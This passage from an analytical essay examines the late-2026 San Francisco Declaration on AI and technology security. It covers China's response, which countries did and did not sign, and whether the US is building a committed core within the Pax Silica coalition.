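Neither text names China, but the November one makes the signatories' concern about it clearer. It came just before President Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, where Asia-Pacific leaders were gathering. 박 reads the timing as a show of American resolve while China controls the supply of rare earths.

China's foreign ministry replied that AI is a common asset of humanity and that nobody should form exclusive blocs around it. *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, argues that excluding China from supply chains would raise costs and slow product development, and that American export controls have already helped Chinese chipmakers grow.

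The point about cost is fair. If ten governments pay for refineries that duplicate Chinese ones, either taxpayers or chip buyers have to cover the difference. But the newspaper writes as if the market alone shaped these supply chains until Washington interfered, which is hard to reconcile with China's own restrictions on mineral exports.

The article also quotes the Elcano Royal Institute, which described Pax Silica as shared principles "still without an implementation mechanism". Elcano wrote that in January about the original Pax Silica Declaration. The working groups are meant to be such a mechanism, so the quotation is out of date, at least formally.

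### Who did not sign

All ten signatories of the San Francisco Declaration are known or likely signatories of the Statement. If all ten signed the Statement, 25 of its 35 signatories have not signed the Declaration. Estonia, Armenia and Bahrain are among the 25, as are 16 of Pax Silica's 26 members.

No EU member state or Latin American country signed, nor did the EU itself. Germany is the largest economy missing. The Netherlands is the most awkward absence, because ASML's machines are an especially clear example of sensitive technology.

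Helberg expected to fill part of this gap quickly, saying that Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden would sign the following week, according to 박. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) relays a similar Bloomberg report. But on 24 November, Science and Technology Daily still counted only nine participants besides the United States, and none of the three countries had publicly announced a signature by early December.

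The Europeans are the only absentees whose reasons have been reported. They worry mainly about autonomy and vague definitions, according to Euronews. These objections are reasonable. The economic tests for a sensitive technology are broad, and a Dutch minister who is fighting Washington over ASML's exports has good reason to read a promise of stronger enforcement carefully. The EU as a bloc would also need its members' approval, which came slowly even for the milder Pax Silica Declaration.

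The Philippines has given no public reason for its absence. Its government faced mass protests against the Pax Silica hub that same week. Maxwell, citing the *New York Times*, writes that more than 70 organizations had joined the network opposing the hub, and that the government estimated the hub's water use at up to 90 million liters a day. Signing another document then would have been badly timed, but the Philippines may not have been invited. Kazakhstan has not explained its absence either. It had signed the WAICO agreement, which would have made it an unlikely invitee to a meeting about trusted partners.

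### A committed core, or the limit of what partners will accept

Washington may be building a small, committed group inside a larger, looser one. Thirty-five friendly governments signed the Statement, 26 belong to Pax Silica, and ten accepted common definitions in San Francisco and agreed to work on them. This reading fits what Helberg said in January about starting projects with a few partners and expanding whatever worked. It also fits the August draft, which *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes as a loyalty test.

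The State Department encourages this reading. It announced that the coalition now has "a common baseline and a path to act on it". Erez Askal, who heads Israel's National AI Directorate, likewise spoke of translating "a shared vision into practical steps".

The other reading is that few partners will go beyond general words. The count of ten signatures out of 26 may be weak evidence for this, because if the State Department invited only the founders, most of the other 16 may never have had the chance to refuse. Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden are better evidence, since Helberg expected them to sign within days and they apparently had not done so more than two weeks later. But slow paperwork could explain the delay, and a German signature would weaken this reading.

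Of the ten signatories, Australia, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom are treaty allies of the United States, and most of the others have close defense ties with it. These governments already had strong reasons to keep military technology away from American rivals, so their signatures are weak evidence of whether anyone will accept a new burden for Pax Silica.

By early December, the evidence favored the first reading of what Washington wants. The definitions and working groups go beyond what the Statement's signatories agreed to, and Helberg clearly hoped to add more countries. The evidence did not yet show that the core was committed to much. No working group had publicly reported a meeting or published a list of protected technologies.

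Ports would be a good place to look for stronger evidence. Australia leased the port of Darwin to a Chinese company in 2015, and its government promised ten years later to return it to Australian control, so the declaration would deserve little credit for progress there. Israel is a harder test, because a Chinese state-owned company opened a container terminal at Haifa in 2021. If Israel restricted that company's access to cargo data and cited the declaration as a reason, it would be accepting a burden that the Statement does not require.
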